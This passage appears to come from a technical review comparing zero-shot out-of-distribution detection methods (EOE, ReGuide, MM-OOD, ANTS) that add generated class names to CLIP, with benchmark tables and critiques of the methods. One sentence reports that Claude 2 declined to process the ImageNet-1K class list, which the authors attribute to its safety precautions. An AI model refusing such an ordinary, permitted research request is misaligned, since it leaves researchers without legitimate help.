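| iNaturalist | 32.20 (94.59) | 87.30 (86.09) | 1.47 (99.57) |
| SUN | 38.80 (92.25) | 81.51 (81.20) | 7.11 (98.37) |
| Places | 46.20 (90.31) | 73.06 (83.39) | 25.32 (94.28) |
| Textures | 58.50 (86.12) | 98.90 (76.46) | 24.88 (95.30) |
| Average | 43.93 (90.82) | 85.19 (81.79) | 14.69 (96.88) |

Captioning gives an average FPR95 nearly twice MCM's. On Textures, its FPR95 is above the 95% that an uninformative score would give. The same kind of score, the total probability of the known names, works very well with the true names at a temperature of 0.01. Even at a temperature of 1, which suits this score badly, the true names give an average FPR95 of 64.20%. Most of the error therefore seems to come from the captioned names rather than from adding up probabilities.

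COCO's vocabulary can't be the whole explanation either, because LLaVA's is much larger. The paper gives two reasons: captioners produce synonyms of the known names for known-class images, and they name outliers badly if they haven't learned about them. The iNaturalist result supports the first reason. An AUROC of 86% means most known-class images still score better than most plants, while an FPR95 of 87% means at least a twentieth of them score very badly. This pattern would appear if some known-class images lost their probability to a synonym.

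The test has its own weaknesses. The researchers built this version of ZOC as a rival to their own method, which takes its names from a dictionary. They also don't make clear whether they compared each image only with its own words or with the whole filtered pool. If they used the whole pool, the test lost the main advantage of captioning, because words from other pictures could match a known-class image by accident. The result is strong evidence against this pipeline but weaker evidence against per-image names in general.

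### Letting a newer model choose as well

Kim, Lee and Hwang (2024), in *Reflexive Guidance*, obtained much better results by replacing both CLIP and the captioner with a multimodal language model. Their method, ReGuide, prompts the model twice for each image. The model first proposes 20 class names that are visually similar to the image and 20 that are dissimilar. It then gives a confidence to every known class name, every name it proposed and the option "none of these classes". The score is the highest confidence among the known names, after a softmax over all the confidences.

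The 200 known classes came from ImageNet, and the outliers came from NINCO, SSB-hard, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs. For one model, Kim and colleagues also tried names that GPT-4o had proposed from the class names alone, as Cao and colleagues did. The results below are percentages over all outliers. FPR90 is measured like FPR95, but with a threshold that keeps 90% of the known-class images.

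| Model that classifies | Extra names | FPR90 | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-26B | none | 73.12 | 73.12 | 63.11 |
| InternVL2-26B | from the class names | 62.41 | 62.64 | 65.88 |
| InternVL2-26B | from each image | 10.24 | 10.27 | 93.19 |
| InternVL2-76B | none | 44.46 | 44.46 | 75.30 |
| InternVL2-76B | from each image | 8.92 | 64.36 | 90.60 |
| GPT-4o | none | 15.62 | 19.34 | 89.85 |
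| GPT-4o | from each image | 4.02 | 25.66 | 94.61 |

The first three rows are the best direct evidence for proposing names from the image. In all three, the open model InternVL2-26B classified the images, and the names it proposed from them helped far more than the names GPT-4o proposed from the list. The gain was largest for near outliers. On SSB-hard, InternVL2-26B's AUROC rose from 52.51%, barely better than guessing, to 90.41%. In one example, a model had called a donut a bagel, a known class. With the new names available, it chose "chocolate dipped donut".

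Part of this gain comes from a weak starting point. Without extra names, InternVL2-26B answered "none of these classes" for only 27% of the outliers and tended to pick a class from the list for the rest. Adding specific alternatives raised the share it placed outside the list to 89%. Its accuracy on known-class images also rose, from 91.23% to 93.53%, when it should have fallen if the model were mainly favouring names it had just proposed, whatever the picture showed. Kim and colleagues suggest that similar names help a model detect fine differences. For a toy poodle that GPT-4o had first mislabelled, for example, the proposed names included the poodle crosses cockapoo and cavapoo. However, these comparisons count only answers in the required format, and the share of such answers from InternVL2-26B rose from 61% to 86%, so the results with and without extra names don't cover quite the same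 images.

The two stronger models show the old weakness again. Their AUROC and FPR90 improved, but their FPR95 got worse, rising by 20 points for InternVL2-76B. Kim and colleagues traced this to a small group of known-class images whose official label describes the picture poorly or covers only one of several objects in it. The models proposed a more suitable name and chose it with high confidence. Kim and colleagues blame the labels rather than the method, which is fair when a label is wrong. But a photo that shows a known class next to something else is ordinary input for a classifier, and a user would probably want it accepted. The test had only 400 known-class images, so FPR95 depended on the 20 or so with the lowest scores, and its exact value means little.

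Kim and colleagues used 5% of the benchmark, 4,170 images, because the models take a lot of resources to run. Generating names for each image generally requires more computation. ZOC has to run a decoder twice as deep as CLIP's image encoder, once for every word of the caption, and then compare the image with a new list. Its vocabulary is fixed, so CLIP could process all the words in advance, but the captioning can't start until the image arrives. With a fixed list, nearly all the work can be done beforehand, and *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* compares an image with 10,000 dictionary names in about a millisecond. *Vision Also You Need* (2026), which adds a multimodal model to CLIP, reports a computation time close to that of Cao and colleagues' method, which queries a language model once for the whole list of classes.

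## The case for asking a language model once, from the class names alone

A captioner receives the image but not the list of known classes, so it describes a known-class image with words that compete with the correct name. A language model can start from the list instead. Given "horse", it can propose animals that someone might mistake for a horse, and the prompt can instruct it to leave out names already on the list.

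EOE gets its names by asking a language model once, from the class names alone. CLIP rejects outliers well when it has their true names, so Cao and colleagues conclude that the weak point is the list of names rather than CLIP. In their poster, they argue that language models can supply substitutes for the true names because the models have learned the visual features of many categories. Even a model trained only on text has processed many descriptions of horses and zebras.

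One list serves every image, and making it requires no photographs or training. A person can also read a fixed list and remove bad names before using it, which isn't feasible when the names change with every image.

The drawback is that the language model has to guess the outlier classes in advance. EOE addresses this partly through its prompts and partly by claiming that a roughly suitable name is good enough.

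### Three prompts

Cao and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each kind of outlier.

With the far prompt, the language model receives all the known class names, summarises them into broad groups by appearance, and then lists $L$ things that look like those groups but have no direct relation to them. Because the lookalikes are for groups, $L$ doesn't have to grow with the number of classes, so the prompt is practical for a list as long as ImageNet-1K.

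The near prompt is a request, made separately for each known class, for a few categories that look similar to that class but belong to a different group. With three names per class, ten known classes yield up to 30 generated names.

The fine-grained prompt gives the category of the known classes, such as birds, and asks for $L$ other members that aren't on the list. It doesn't mention appearance, presumably because bird species already look alike.

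Each prompt includes a worked example and the opening words of the answer, followed by a dash, so that the model continues with a bulleted list. These are some of the names that came back:

| Prompt | Known classes | Generated names |
|---|---|---|
| Far | Food-101 dishes | orchid, watermelon, sunflower, neon graffiti |
| Far | ImageNet-1K | sunflower, waterfall, desert, rainbow, iceberg |
| Near | horse | zebra, giraffe, deer |
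| Fine-grained | 50 of the dishes | chicken tacos, durian, affogato, pizza |

The language model followed its instructions loosely. The near prompt specifies categories "from broader and different domains", but the model suggested "zebra", an animal very similar to a horse. This mistake happens to be useful, because a detector needs names like "zebra".

The names GPT-3.5 produced for ImageNet-1K are harder to explain as lookalikes. They are nearly all landscapes, plants and weather, while ImageNet consists largely of animals and manufactured objects. GPT-3.5 may have followed the worked example in the far prompt, which gives a husky, a Garfield cat, churches and trucks as the known classes and black stone, mountain, ginkgo tree, river and rapeseed as the answer. If so, part of what EOE gets from the far prompt comes from the example that Cao and colleagues wrote, not from GPT-3.5's ability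 to name lookalikes.

### The settings

The main experiments use GPT-3.5-turbo-16k, an OpenAI model from 2023, with its temperature set to 0. This temperature controls how randomly the language model chooses words and is separate from the $\tau$ in CLIP's softmax. Cao and colleagues generated three lists of names for each set of known classes, deleted names that exactly matched a known class, and averaged the results.

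The number of names, normally 500 or three per known class, matters less than one might expect. These are average FPR95 figures in percent at the usual $\beta$ of 0.25:

| Test | MCM | Fewest names | Middle | Most names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K against four far sets (100, 300 or 500 names) | 42.77 | 33.36 | 32.94 | 30.09 |
| Four fine-grained tests (100, 300 or 500 names) | 68.72 | 62.23 | 61.83 | 60.52 |
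| ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 (1, 3 or 10 names per class) | 11.20 | 8.40 | 9.07 | 9.92 |

In the first two rows, the first 100 names account for about three quarters of the improvement, partly because later names often repeat earlier ones with small changes. In the near tests, one name per class does best on average. Going from one name per class to ten improves the result from 7.40% to 3.63% with ImageNet-10 as the known classes, but worsens it from 9.40% to 16.20% with ImageNet-20.

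### Wrong names that catch outliers anyway

Cao and colleagues argue that the language model only has to name something that looks like the outlier, since CLIP will then match the outlier to that name rather than to a known class. They don't expect the language model to guess the true classes, because a deployed classifier can be given almost any image. Their evidence is the two earlier cases, where CLIP matched steam locomotives to "submarine" and antelopes to "giraffe".

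They found these cases with t-SNE, which plots long lists of numbers as points on a page so that similar lists end up close together. Each point is an outlier image, and the numbers are its softmax probabilities. The outliers tend to form one mass when only the known names are used, but adding the generated names tends to separate them into clusters by unseen class, each with a generated name that fits it best.

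The plots show that the mechanism is possible, but they are weak evidence that it explains the results. A detector needs to separate steam locomotives from the known classes, not from other outliers, and the clusters don't measure this. ImageNet-10 includes container ships, which surely look at least as much like submarines as steam locomotives do, so the name "submarine" might also lower the scores of known-class images. Cao and colleagues also don't count how many outliers match some generated name better than every known one. The pictures of submarines beside the clusters came from an image generator, so they only illustrate the resemblance.

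Some of the generated names match the true outlier classes, which complicates the claim that names help without matching them. The near prompt turned "horse" into "zebra", and zebra is one of the ImageNet-20 classes that serve as outliers when ImageNet-10 is the class list. A cleaner test would delete every generated name that matches a true one and measure again, but Cao and colleagues don't report one.

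Comparing generated names with the true ones says more about how good a near miss is:

| Known classes | Outliers | FPR95, MCM (%) | Generated names (%) | True outlier names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | Places | 6.66 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 5.00 | 4.20 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 17.40 | 13.93 | 0.20 |

When the known classes are birds and the unfamiliar images are scenes, wrong names work almost as well as right ones, because almost anything that isn't a bird fits a photo of a street better than "Laysan albatross" does. Wrong names help much less in the two near tests, where the outliers resemble known classes. There, the generated names achieve only about a fifth of the improvement possible with the true names, even though a few of them may be correct.

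### Does the prompt have to ask for lookalikes?

If wrong names help because they resemble the known classes, names that don't resemble any of them should help less. Cao and colleagues tested this with two other versions of the prompt. One asked for categories that look dissimilar to the known classes, and the other, which they call "irrelevant", dropped the condition about appearance. For "horse", the dissimilar version returned pineapple, laptop and mountain, and the irrelevant version returned pineapple, laptop and sunglasses.

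This comparison uses the same three harder tests as their comparison of scores, with Textures, NINCO and unknown dishes as the outliers. The figures are FPR95 in percent, except those in the last column.

| Names | Textures | NINCO | Food | Average | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 57.85 | 79.40 | 43.38 | 60.21 | 84.04 |
| Irrelevant | 60.69 | 79.36 | 41.89 | 60.64 | 83.39 |
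| Dissimilar | 58.86 | 75.10 | 40.00 | 57.98 | 84.58 |
| Lookalike | 57.55 | 73.63 | 37.95 | 56.37 | 84.85 |

Lookalike names do best on every test, and irrelevant names do no better than none. This supports the claimed mechanism better than the clusters do, because it shows that the improvement doesn't come from simply adding arbitrary names to the list.

But according to the theory, the dissimilar names should be the worst of the three. Instead they improve on MCM by 2.2 points, only 1.6 less than the 3.8-point improvement from the names the theory recommends. It is also hard to see how resemblance would explain the 2.7-point gap between the dissimilar and irrelevant names, since the two prompts gave nearly the same answer for "horse".

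The design of the test may partly explain the result. All three printed prompts use the same worked example, which suggests trumpets, helmets and rucksacks for "water jug", whether the instruction asks for similar things, dissimilar things or neither. The example therefore contradicts the instruction in at least one version. In the food test, the "lookalike" result comes from the standard fine-grained prompt, which doesn't ask for lookalikes, so it is unclear what the other two versions changed.

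### Choosing a prompt without knowing the outliers

A user who has to choose between the far, near and fine-grained prompts has to know roughly what kind of outlier to expect. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, though they consider it minor. To see how much it matters, they ran the far prompt on all the near and fine-grained tests, with these FPR95 results in percent:

| Known classes | MCM | Prompt written for the task | Far prompt |
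|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | 5.00 | 4.20 | 5.47 |
| ImageNet-20 | 17.40 | 13.93 | 11.40 |
| 100 bird species | 83.58 | 74.74 | 77.84 |
| 98 car models | 83.99 | 76.83 | 76.24 |
| 50 food classes | 43.38 | 37.95 | 39.98 |
| 18 pet breeds | 63.92 | 52.55 | 67.27 |

The far prompt still beats MCM on four of the six tests, and on two of those it also beats the prompt written for the task. It does surprisingly well on cars, where one would expect the names of other car models to be far more useful. On pets, using the far prompt instead of the one written for the task raises FPR95 by almost 15 points and makes the detector worse than MCM. A user who doesn't know what kinds of unfamiliar images will appear could reasonably start with the far prompt, but shouldn't be very confident in it.

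### A stronger language model adds little

If EOE depends on the language model's knowledge, a model with more knowledge should produce better names. Cao and colleagues repeated the three harder tests with four other models. Mixtral-8x7B is an open model from Mistral, Claude 3 Haiku was Anthropic's small model of early 2024, and Gemini-Pro is Google's. FPR95 is again in percent.

| Language model | Textures | NINCO | Food | Average | Average AUROC |
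|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 57.85 | 79.40 | 43.38 | 60.21 | 84.04 |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.55 | 73.63 | 37.95 | 56.37 | 84.85 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 54.40 | 73.80 | 37.08 | 55.09 | 85.00 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.95 | 73.70 | 33.48 | 54.71 | 84.93 |
| Gemini-Pro | 56.56 | 72.88 | 33.73 | 54.39 | 85.19 |
| GPT-4 | 53.65 | 73.41 | 35.66 | 54.24 | 85.04 |

All five models beat MCM on average, so the method doesn't depend on one company's model. GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-3.5 on most tasks, but here it improves FPR95 by only 2.1 points and AUROC by 0.2. Mixtral comes within half a point of GPT-4's FPR95. On NINCO, the five models' FPR95 scores are within one point of each other, and GPT-4 has the lowest AUROC (74.96%, against 76.93% for GPT-3.5).

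Using the true outlier names more than halves the FPR95 obtained with GPT-4's names on both Textures and food, so better names would help a great deal, but the stronger model didn't find them. A plausible reason is that the model mostly has to guess, because a list of ImageNet classes contains little information about which textures someone will later photograph, however much the model knows about textures.

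Claude 2 and LLaMA2-7B both achieved a lower FPR95 than GPT-3.5 with ImageNet-10 as the known classes. But Claude 2 declined to process a list as long as ImageNet-1K, which Cao and colleagues attribute to its safety precautions, and LLaMA2-7B didn't keep to the required output format.

A poor list of names can also be worse than no list. *Vision Also You Need* reran EOE with names from two small multimodal models. With Food-101 as the known classes and the four far sets as outliers, average FPR95 was 2.22% with names from LLaVA-1.5 and 4.22% with names from the newer Qwen2-VL, compared with 2.95% for MCM, which uses no such list. On ImageNet-1K, names from LLaVA-1.5 gave an average of 58% to 60%, about twice the 30.09% that Cao and colleagues report with GPT-3.5. A third model, InternVL2.5, could respond to EOE's text-only question by saying that it didn't understand the image. The exact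 gaps deserve little weight, because *Vision Also You Need* proposes a rival to EOE and its MCM results differ from those of Cao and colleagues, but they do suggest that the choice of language model matters.

### The same prompts with a newer model

All of these language models are old, and later tests of EOE have not always used newer ones. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) still used GPT-3.5.

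In the most informative recent test, Rozumnyi and colleagues (2026) gave EOE's three prompts to GPT-5.4, a far more capable OpenAI model. They generated 30 lists of 500 names with each prompt and tested them with eight image-text models, including two versions of CLIP. The known classes were those of ImageNet-1K. The table shows the average FPR95 in percent, ± the standard deviation between lists. Fi-ImageNet-1k is their own outlier set, made up of ImageNet photographs that turned out to show none of the 1,000 known classes.

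| Outliers | MCM | Fine-grained prompt | Near prompt | Far prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 79.7 | 70.2 ± 7.8 | 83.4 ± 2.9 | 78.4 ± 6.7 |
| NINCO | 60.9 | 46.8 ± 11.1 | 61.7 ± 6.3 | 55.2 ± 11.0 |
| SSB-hard | 78.2 | 67.1 ± 9.7 | 80.4 ± 4.4 | 74.7 ± 8.9 |
| iNaturalist plants | 41.8 | 29.8 ± 15.2 | 30.8 ± 9.9 | 33.9 ± 11.2 |
| Places | 58.7 | 66.9 ± 5.1 | 54.4 ± 9.6 | 54.7 ± 10.8 |
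| Textures | 55.3 | 58.9 ± 3.2 | 57.4 ± 3.7 | 57.9 ± 7.0 |

The choice of prompt matters much more here than the choice of language model did in 2024. The fine-grained prompt beats the near prompt by 15 points on NINCO but trails it by more than 12 on Places. The near prompt was meant for near outliers, yet it does worse than MCM on all three sets of them in the table. The reason may be its instruction to name things from "different domains", if GPT-5.4 follows that instruction more closely than GPT-3.5 did. The limit of 500 names may also hurt it, since that allows only one name for every two known classes.

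Fi-ImageNet-1k makes this easier to see because Rozumnyi and colleagues marked which of its images show a close sibling of a known class, such as another breed of dog. On those images, the near prompt has an FPR95 of 94.9%, about what random scores would give, while the fine-grained prompt has 71.4%. On the remaining images, all three prompts have an FPR95 between 68.8% and 70.1%, better than MCM's 75.6%.

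The variation between lists is perhaps the most important result. Two requests to the same model with the same prompt can easily produce lists that score 10 points apart on NINCO. Cao and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and averaged the results from three lists, which should reduce the variation, but they don't report how much remained. If it was even a third as large as in the newer test, chance could explain both the two-point difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the 1.6-point difference between lookalike and dissimilar names.

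We can't tell from these results how much GPT-5.4 improves on GPT-3.5, because Rozumnyi and colleagues didn't run an older language model for comparison. They also used different image-text models and a temperature of 0.01, and based their version of the EOE score on the total probability of the known names instead of the largest one. The newer model still hasn't solved the problem. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the average FPR95 is 70.2% with the best of the three prompts, compared with 13.8% with the true outlier names.

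Rozumnyi and colleagues got a larger improvement when they asked GPT-5.4 for 20 close siblings of each known class, which gave about 19,600 different names after they removed those already on the list. With these names and no outlier penalty, average FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k fell to 58.6%, and the standard deviation between lists was only 1.0 to 1.5 points. This list is about 40 times as long, so the improvement may come from the number of names as well as the change in question.

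On eight of the 13 other sets of outliers, the longer list does worse than the 500 names from EOE's fine-grained prompt. For the iNaturalist plants, its FPR95 is 40.4%, compared with 29.8% for the shorter list. Listing siblings relies on the outliers resembling the known classes, and asking for more names increases that reliance.

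## The case for showing images to a multimodal model

GPT-5.4 wrote all 19,600 sibling names before any image had arrived, so even a list that long consists of guesses. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *ANTS* that such guesses tend to be far from the outliers that actually appear. On a t-SNE plot, names from EOE and from NegLabel, the dictionary method of *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, lie some way from photographs in SUN, while descriptions by a multimodal language model that had seen suspected outliers lie closer. The plot only illustrates the argument, because CLIP doesn't reject images by their distance on a plot, but the large gap between generated names and true outlier names in earlier tests supports it.

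Zhu and colleagues also object that EOE's near prompt is used to generate lookalikes of every known class, though outliers usually resemble only a few of them. They add that the user has to know in advance which prompt to choose.

Two recent systems use images to improve the names. MM-OOD, the method of *Vision Also You Need*, shows a multimodal model pictures before detection begins. ANTS (Adaptive Negative Textual Space) instead shows the model test images that look like outliers, so only ANTS obtains any information about the real outliers.

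### MM-OOD: a picture with the question

For near outliers, MM-OOD picks one representative photograph of each known class. It averages the CLIP vectors of all the photographs of class $i$ and takes the one closest to the average:

$$I_i^{*} = \arg\min_{I_{ij}} \left\lVert f(I_{ij}) - \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{m=1}^{N_i} f(I_{im}) \right\rVert$$

Here $f$ is the image encoder and $N_i$ is the number of photographs of the class. The method then gives LLaVA-1.5 the photograph and the class name, with a prompt worded nearly the same as EOE's near prompt. It adds the generated names to the known ones and uses EOE's score with $\beta = 0.25$ to decide which images to reject.

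This procedure requires labelled photographs of every known class, so the near branch isn't zero-shot as Miyai and colleagues or *NegRefine* (2025) define the term, although *Vision Also You Need* presents it as zero-shot. The paper compares its method with EOE, which doesn't use such photographs.

With ImageNet-10 as the known classes and ImageNet-20 as the outliers, MM-OOD has an FPR95 of 3.84%, compared with 7.01% for EOE and 5.72% for MCM. With the roles reversed, MM-OOD has 5.18%, EOE 6.37% and MCM 9.05%. MM-OOD's average of 4.51% is the best of the three, but Cao and colleagues reported 4.20% for EOE on the first test, so much of the improvement over EOE on that test may come from a weak rerun of EOE. All three methods are far from the 0.20% achieved with the true outlier names.

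The far branch exists because photographs of known classes made the far results worse. Shown a picture of a dish, LLaVA tended to propose things close to that dish. MM-OOD therefore replaces the photograph with an artificial picture of something else, in a procedure called sketch-generate-elaborate:

1. GPT-4 summarises the known classes into a small number of broad groups.
2. LLaVA proposes possible outliers for these groups, and MM-OOD selects the proposal least like the group (the sketch).
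3. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, makes a picture of it.
4. LLaVA receives this picture together with the text and proposes the final names (the elaboration).

The artificial picture contains no evidence about what users will photograph. At best, it steers LLaVA away from the known classes, which a better text prompt might also do.

These figures are FPR95 percentages averaged over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, with 12 generated names per known class. MaxLogit is the largest raw similarity to a known name and uses no generated names.

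| Known classes | MCM | MaxLogit | EOE with LLaVA | MM-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 13.91 | 3.86 | 3.82 | 3.94 |
| 196 car models | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 101 dishes | 2.95 | 1.93 | 2.22 | 1.12 |
| 37 pet breeds | 6.01 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Average | 5.84 | 1.59 | 1.65 | 1.43 |

MM-OOD's lead over EOE comes entirely from food. EOE does slightly better on birds and pets, and the two tie on cars. MaxLogit, which needs no language model, beats EOE on average and comes within 0.16 points of MM-OOD.

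MM-OOD's lead on food also depends on the number of broad groups, which is 20 in the table. With 40 groups, EOE improves to 1.22% and MM-OOD only to 1.07%. With those figures in the table, the averages would be 1.40% for EOE and 1.42% for MM-OOD, so MM-OOD would lose its overall advantage. A separate running-time test, again with food and 12 names per class, gives 1.07% for EOE and 0.45% for MM-OOD. Results for nominally the same setting can therefore differ by more than the advantage in the main table.

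Some evidence suggests that the pictures produce better names when the groups are broad. With 20 groups and six names per class, raising $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.75 increases EOE's FPR95 on food from 2.21% to 7.25%, but MM-OOD's only from 1.29% to 3.07%. A stronger penalty hurts more when generated names also fit known-class images, so MM-OOD's names probably overlap less with the dishes. With 40 groups the difference disappears, and EOE is marginally better at a $\beta$ of 0.75 (3.93% against 4.10%).

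One run of MM-OOD with the food classes took about 125 minutes on an A100 GPU, compared with 120 for EOE. The pictures hardly help on ImageNet-1K, where EOE did badly with LLaVA's names. Averaged over three settings for the number of broad groups, FPR95 is 58.28% for MM-OOD and 59.06% for EOE. MCM, which uses no generated names, scores about 43% or 44% on the same outliers in other papers, so a user would do better with MCM. Random dictionary words also come close to MM-OOD's names in a test on birds (4.30% against 3.90%).

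A user who doesn't know whether to expect near or far outliers still has to choose a branch. *Vision Also You Need* suggests taking half the names from each, but gives no results for the mixture.

### ANTS: names from images that have already arrived

ANTS starts as an ordinary dictionary detector and improves its list as test images come in. Unlike ZOC, which captions every image, ANTS is meant to caption only outliers, and it reuses the resulting texts for other images.

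ANTS first looks for likely outliers. For each image, it computes $S_{\text{sum}}$, the total probability of the known class names when they are scored against a list of dictionary words at a temperature of 0.01. It discards images that score 0.9 or more, since these probably belong to known classes, and stores the lower-scoring half of the rest. Zhu and colleagues store a proportion instead of setting a second threshold because no single threshold suited both near and far outliers.

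LLaVA then writes a short description of each stored image, such as a boat floating on water under a cloudy sky. The prompt instructs LLaVA not to mention the known class that CLIP assigned to the image. The first score, $S_{\text{desc}}$, is $S_{\text{sum}}$ with these descriptions as the extra names.

Descriptions work well for far outliers, but a sentence about a small brown bird on a branch fits a known species as well as an unknown one. For near outliers, ANTS therefore asks for lookalike names, and only for the known classes that the stored images resemble. It counts how often CLIP assigns a stored image to each class:

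$$F(y_i) = \frac{\text{stored images that CLIP assigns to } y_i}{\text{all stored images}}$$

The method gives LLaVA the 8% of classes with the largest shares (80 of ImageNet's 1,000), together with stored images. LLaVA suggests names for five things that look like both the image and the class. In one example, it answered donut, pastry, muffin, bread and croissant. A second score, $S_{\text{look}}$, has the same form as $S_{\text{desc}}$ but uses these names instead of the descriptions.

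The final score blends the two:

$$S = \lambda S_{\text{desc}} + (1-\lambda) S_{\text{look}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-a}{(1-a)+(1-b)}$$

Here $a$ is the average of $S_{\text{desc}}$ over the stored images, $b$ is the average of $S_{\text{look}}$, and $\lambda$ now denotes a weight rather than the earlier threshold. A low average means that most of the probability has gone to the new texts rather than the known names, so $\lambda$ gives more weight to the kind of text that fits the suspected outliers better. If $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.5$, as might happen with landscapes, $\lambda$ is 0.64. If $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.3$, it is 0.36.

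The formula for $\lambda$ gives less extreme weights than Zhu and colleagues suggest when they describe it as approaching 1 for far outliers and 0 for near ones. For $\lambda$ to reach 0.9, $1-a$ has to be nine times as large as $1-b$, so the lookalike names would have to fail almost completely on the stored images. When both kinds of text fit the images well, $\lambda$ stays near one half.

### What "false negative labels" means

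Zhu and colleagues blame EOE's poor results on near outliers partly on "false negative labels". They use the term for generated names that are far from the outliers that actually appear, not for names that also fit a known class. If all the outliers are pastries, for example, lookalikes of "bagel" are useful and lookalikes of "sports car" are "false", even if none of them is another name for a sports car.

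A name that matches no outlier can still do harm if it matches images of a known class. The names of sports car lookalikes, for example, probably fit some photographs of sports cars fairly well, so they lower the probability assigned to the known class without helping to detect any outliers. An overlapping name such as "coffee" for "espresso" is a different problem, because it fits the known class no matter how well it also fits the outliers. Choosing classes by their resemblance to the stored images removes lookalikes of irrelevant classes, but it doesn't stop LLaVA from proposing a synonym for a relevant one.

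The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *ANTS* attributes the weakness on near outliers to a lack of names similar to the known classes, rather than a surplus of false ones. Either explanation can be true, depending on the method. A dictionary method that picks words far from the known classes has too few similar names, while EOE has many irrelevant ones.

### How much ANTS improves

The next table gives FPR95 in percent with ImageNet-1K as the known classes. CSP is another dictionary method. AdaNeg stores suspected outliers, as ANTS does, but it compares new images directly with the vectors of those outliers and uses no multimodal model.

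| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 32.20 | 38.80 | 46.20 | 58.50 | 43.93 |
| EOE | 12.29 | 20.40 | 30.16 | 57.63 | 30.09 |
| NegLabel | 1.91 | 20.53 | 35.59 | 43.56 | 25.40 |
| AdaNeg | 0.59 | 9.50 | 34.34 | 31.27 | 18.92 |
| CSP | 1.54 | 13.66 | 29.32 | 25.52 | 17.51 |
| ANTS | 0.76 | 6.50 | 27.45 | 18.52 | 13.31 |

Zhu and colleagues report a 4.2-point improvement, which is the gap between ANTS and CSP. In the revised results, ANTS's average falls to 11.20%, mainly because of a better result on Places (20.21%). The improvement given in the conference abstract is nevertheless smaller, at 3.1 points, which implies a comparison with a stronger method than CSP.

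EOE is barely better than MCM on Textures. It has to predict the textures from the class names, while ANTS has examples of them. The average of 13.31% for ANTS is even slightly below the 14.69% that *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* obtained with the true outlier names. This is plausible, because a description can fit a set of photographs better than its official label does. A method that learns from the test images can therefore do better than one given the true names.

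OpenOOD provides a harder test. Its near sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and its far sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

| Method | Near FPR95 (%) | Near AUROC (%) | Far FPR95 (%) | Far AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 79.02 | 60.11 | 68.54 | 84.77 |
| EOE | 82.93 | 66.94 | 46.73 | 89.14 |
| NegLabel | 68.18 | 76.92 | 27.34 | 93.30 |
| AdaNeg | 67.51 | 76.70 | 17.31 | 96.43 |
| ANTS | 60.98 | 82.15 | 15.38 | 96.50 |

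The MCM row seems to come from a different set-up. With the figures for iNaturalist and Textures in the previous table, MCM's far average would be only about 64% even if it accepted every image from OpenImage-O. Comparing ANTS with AdaNeg is more useful anyway, because both methods can learn from the test images. Without a multimodal model, AdaNeg achieves most of the reduction in FPR95 from NegLabel to ANTS for far outliers, but almost none of it for near outliers. The multimodal model's main contribution on this benchmark may therefore be the lookalike names, although the two methods differ in other ways too.

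Zhu and colleagues also tested parts of ANTS separately on the same benchmark:

| Version | Near FPR95 (%) | Far FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions, without selecting likely outliers | 74.48 | 43.87 |
| Descriptions of selected images | 73.70 | 19.22 |
| Lookalikes of all known classes | 74.36 | 53.82 |
| Lookalikes of selected classes | 63.11 | 23.44 |
| Both, equal weights | 62.05 | 21.65 |
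| Both, adaptive weight | 60.98 | 15.38 |

The selection steps matter most here. Asking for lookalikes of every class does worse than NegLabel on both kinds of outlier, but asking only about relevant classes does better on both. This is good evidence for the complaint about EOE. The adaptive weight helps mostly with far outliers, where equal weights do worse than descriptions alone.

The wording of the prompts also matters. Descriptions of fewer than three words gave worse results, as did asking for names of things that look unlike the relevant classes. The multimodal model's size made little difference for far outliers. Larger models did better on near ones, and LLaVA's 7-billion-parameter version was the best of those tested.

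Zhu and colleagues measured ANTS at 356 images per second on an RTX 3090 graphics processor, compared with 384 for NegLabel. ANTS therefore takes about 0.2 milliseconds longer per image, or 12 seconds longer for 60,000 images. That is very little time for LLaVA to write the several thousand texts that ANTS uses in its main configuration. Zhu and colleagues mention reducing the number of stored images to save time, and they list the multimodal model's computational demands as a limitation, so the measured speed may not apply to the most accurate version.

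### What if the stored images aren't outliers?

Unlike EOE, ANTS needs a stream of test images that contains outliers, and a first detector that can find them. Neither is guaranteed.

A rough calculation shows how easily known-class images can get into the store. Suppose the stream contains 50,000 of them, the number in ImageNet's validation set, and the first detector rejects 5%. NegLabel accepts 20.53% of SUN images at that threshold and, on average, 68.18% of near outliers. (ANTS selects images by a different rule, so its exact shares would differ.)

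| Outliers in the stream | Outliers rejected | Known-class images rejected | Known-class share of rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from SUN | 7,947 | 2,500 | 24% |
| 5,879 from NINCO | 1,871 | 2,500 | 57% |
| 1,000 from SUN | 795 | 2,500 | 76% |
| None | 0 | 2,500 | 100% |

The benchmarks resemble the first two rows. A deployed classifier whose users mostly photograph objects from the known classes would be closer to the last two rows. ANTS stores something even when the stream has no outliers, because it takes half of whatever scores below 0.9.

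Suppose a photo of a husky gets a low score, but CLIP still assigns it to "husky". The prompt tells LLaVA to describe the picture without using that word, so LLaVA might write "a dog lying in the snow". That description then counts as evidence against every later husky. If another husky photo has a similarity of 0.30 to "husky" and 0.29 to the description, "husky" keeps 73% of the probability at a temperature of 0.01. Ten descriptions with the same 0.29 similarity would reduce it to 21%.

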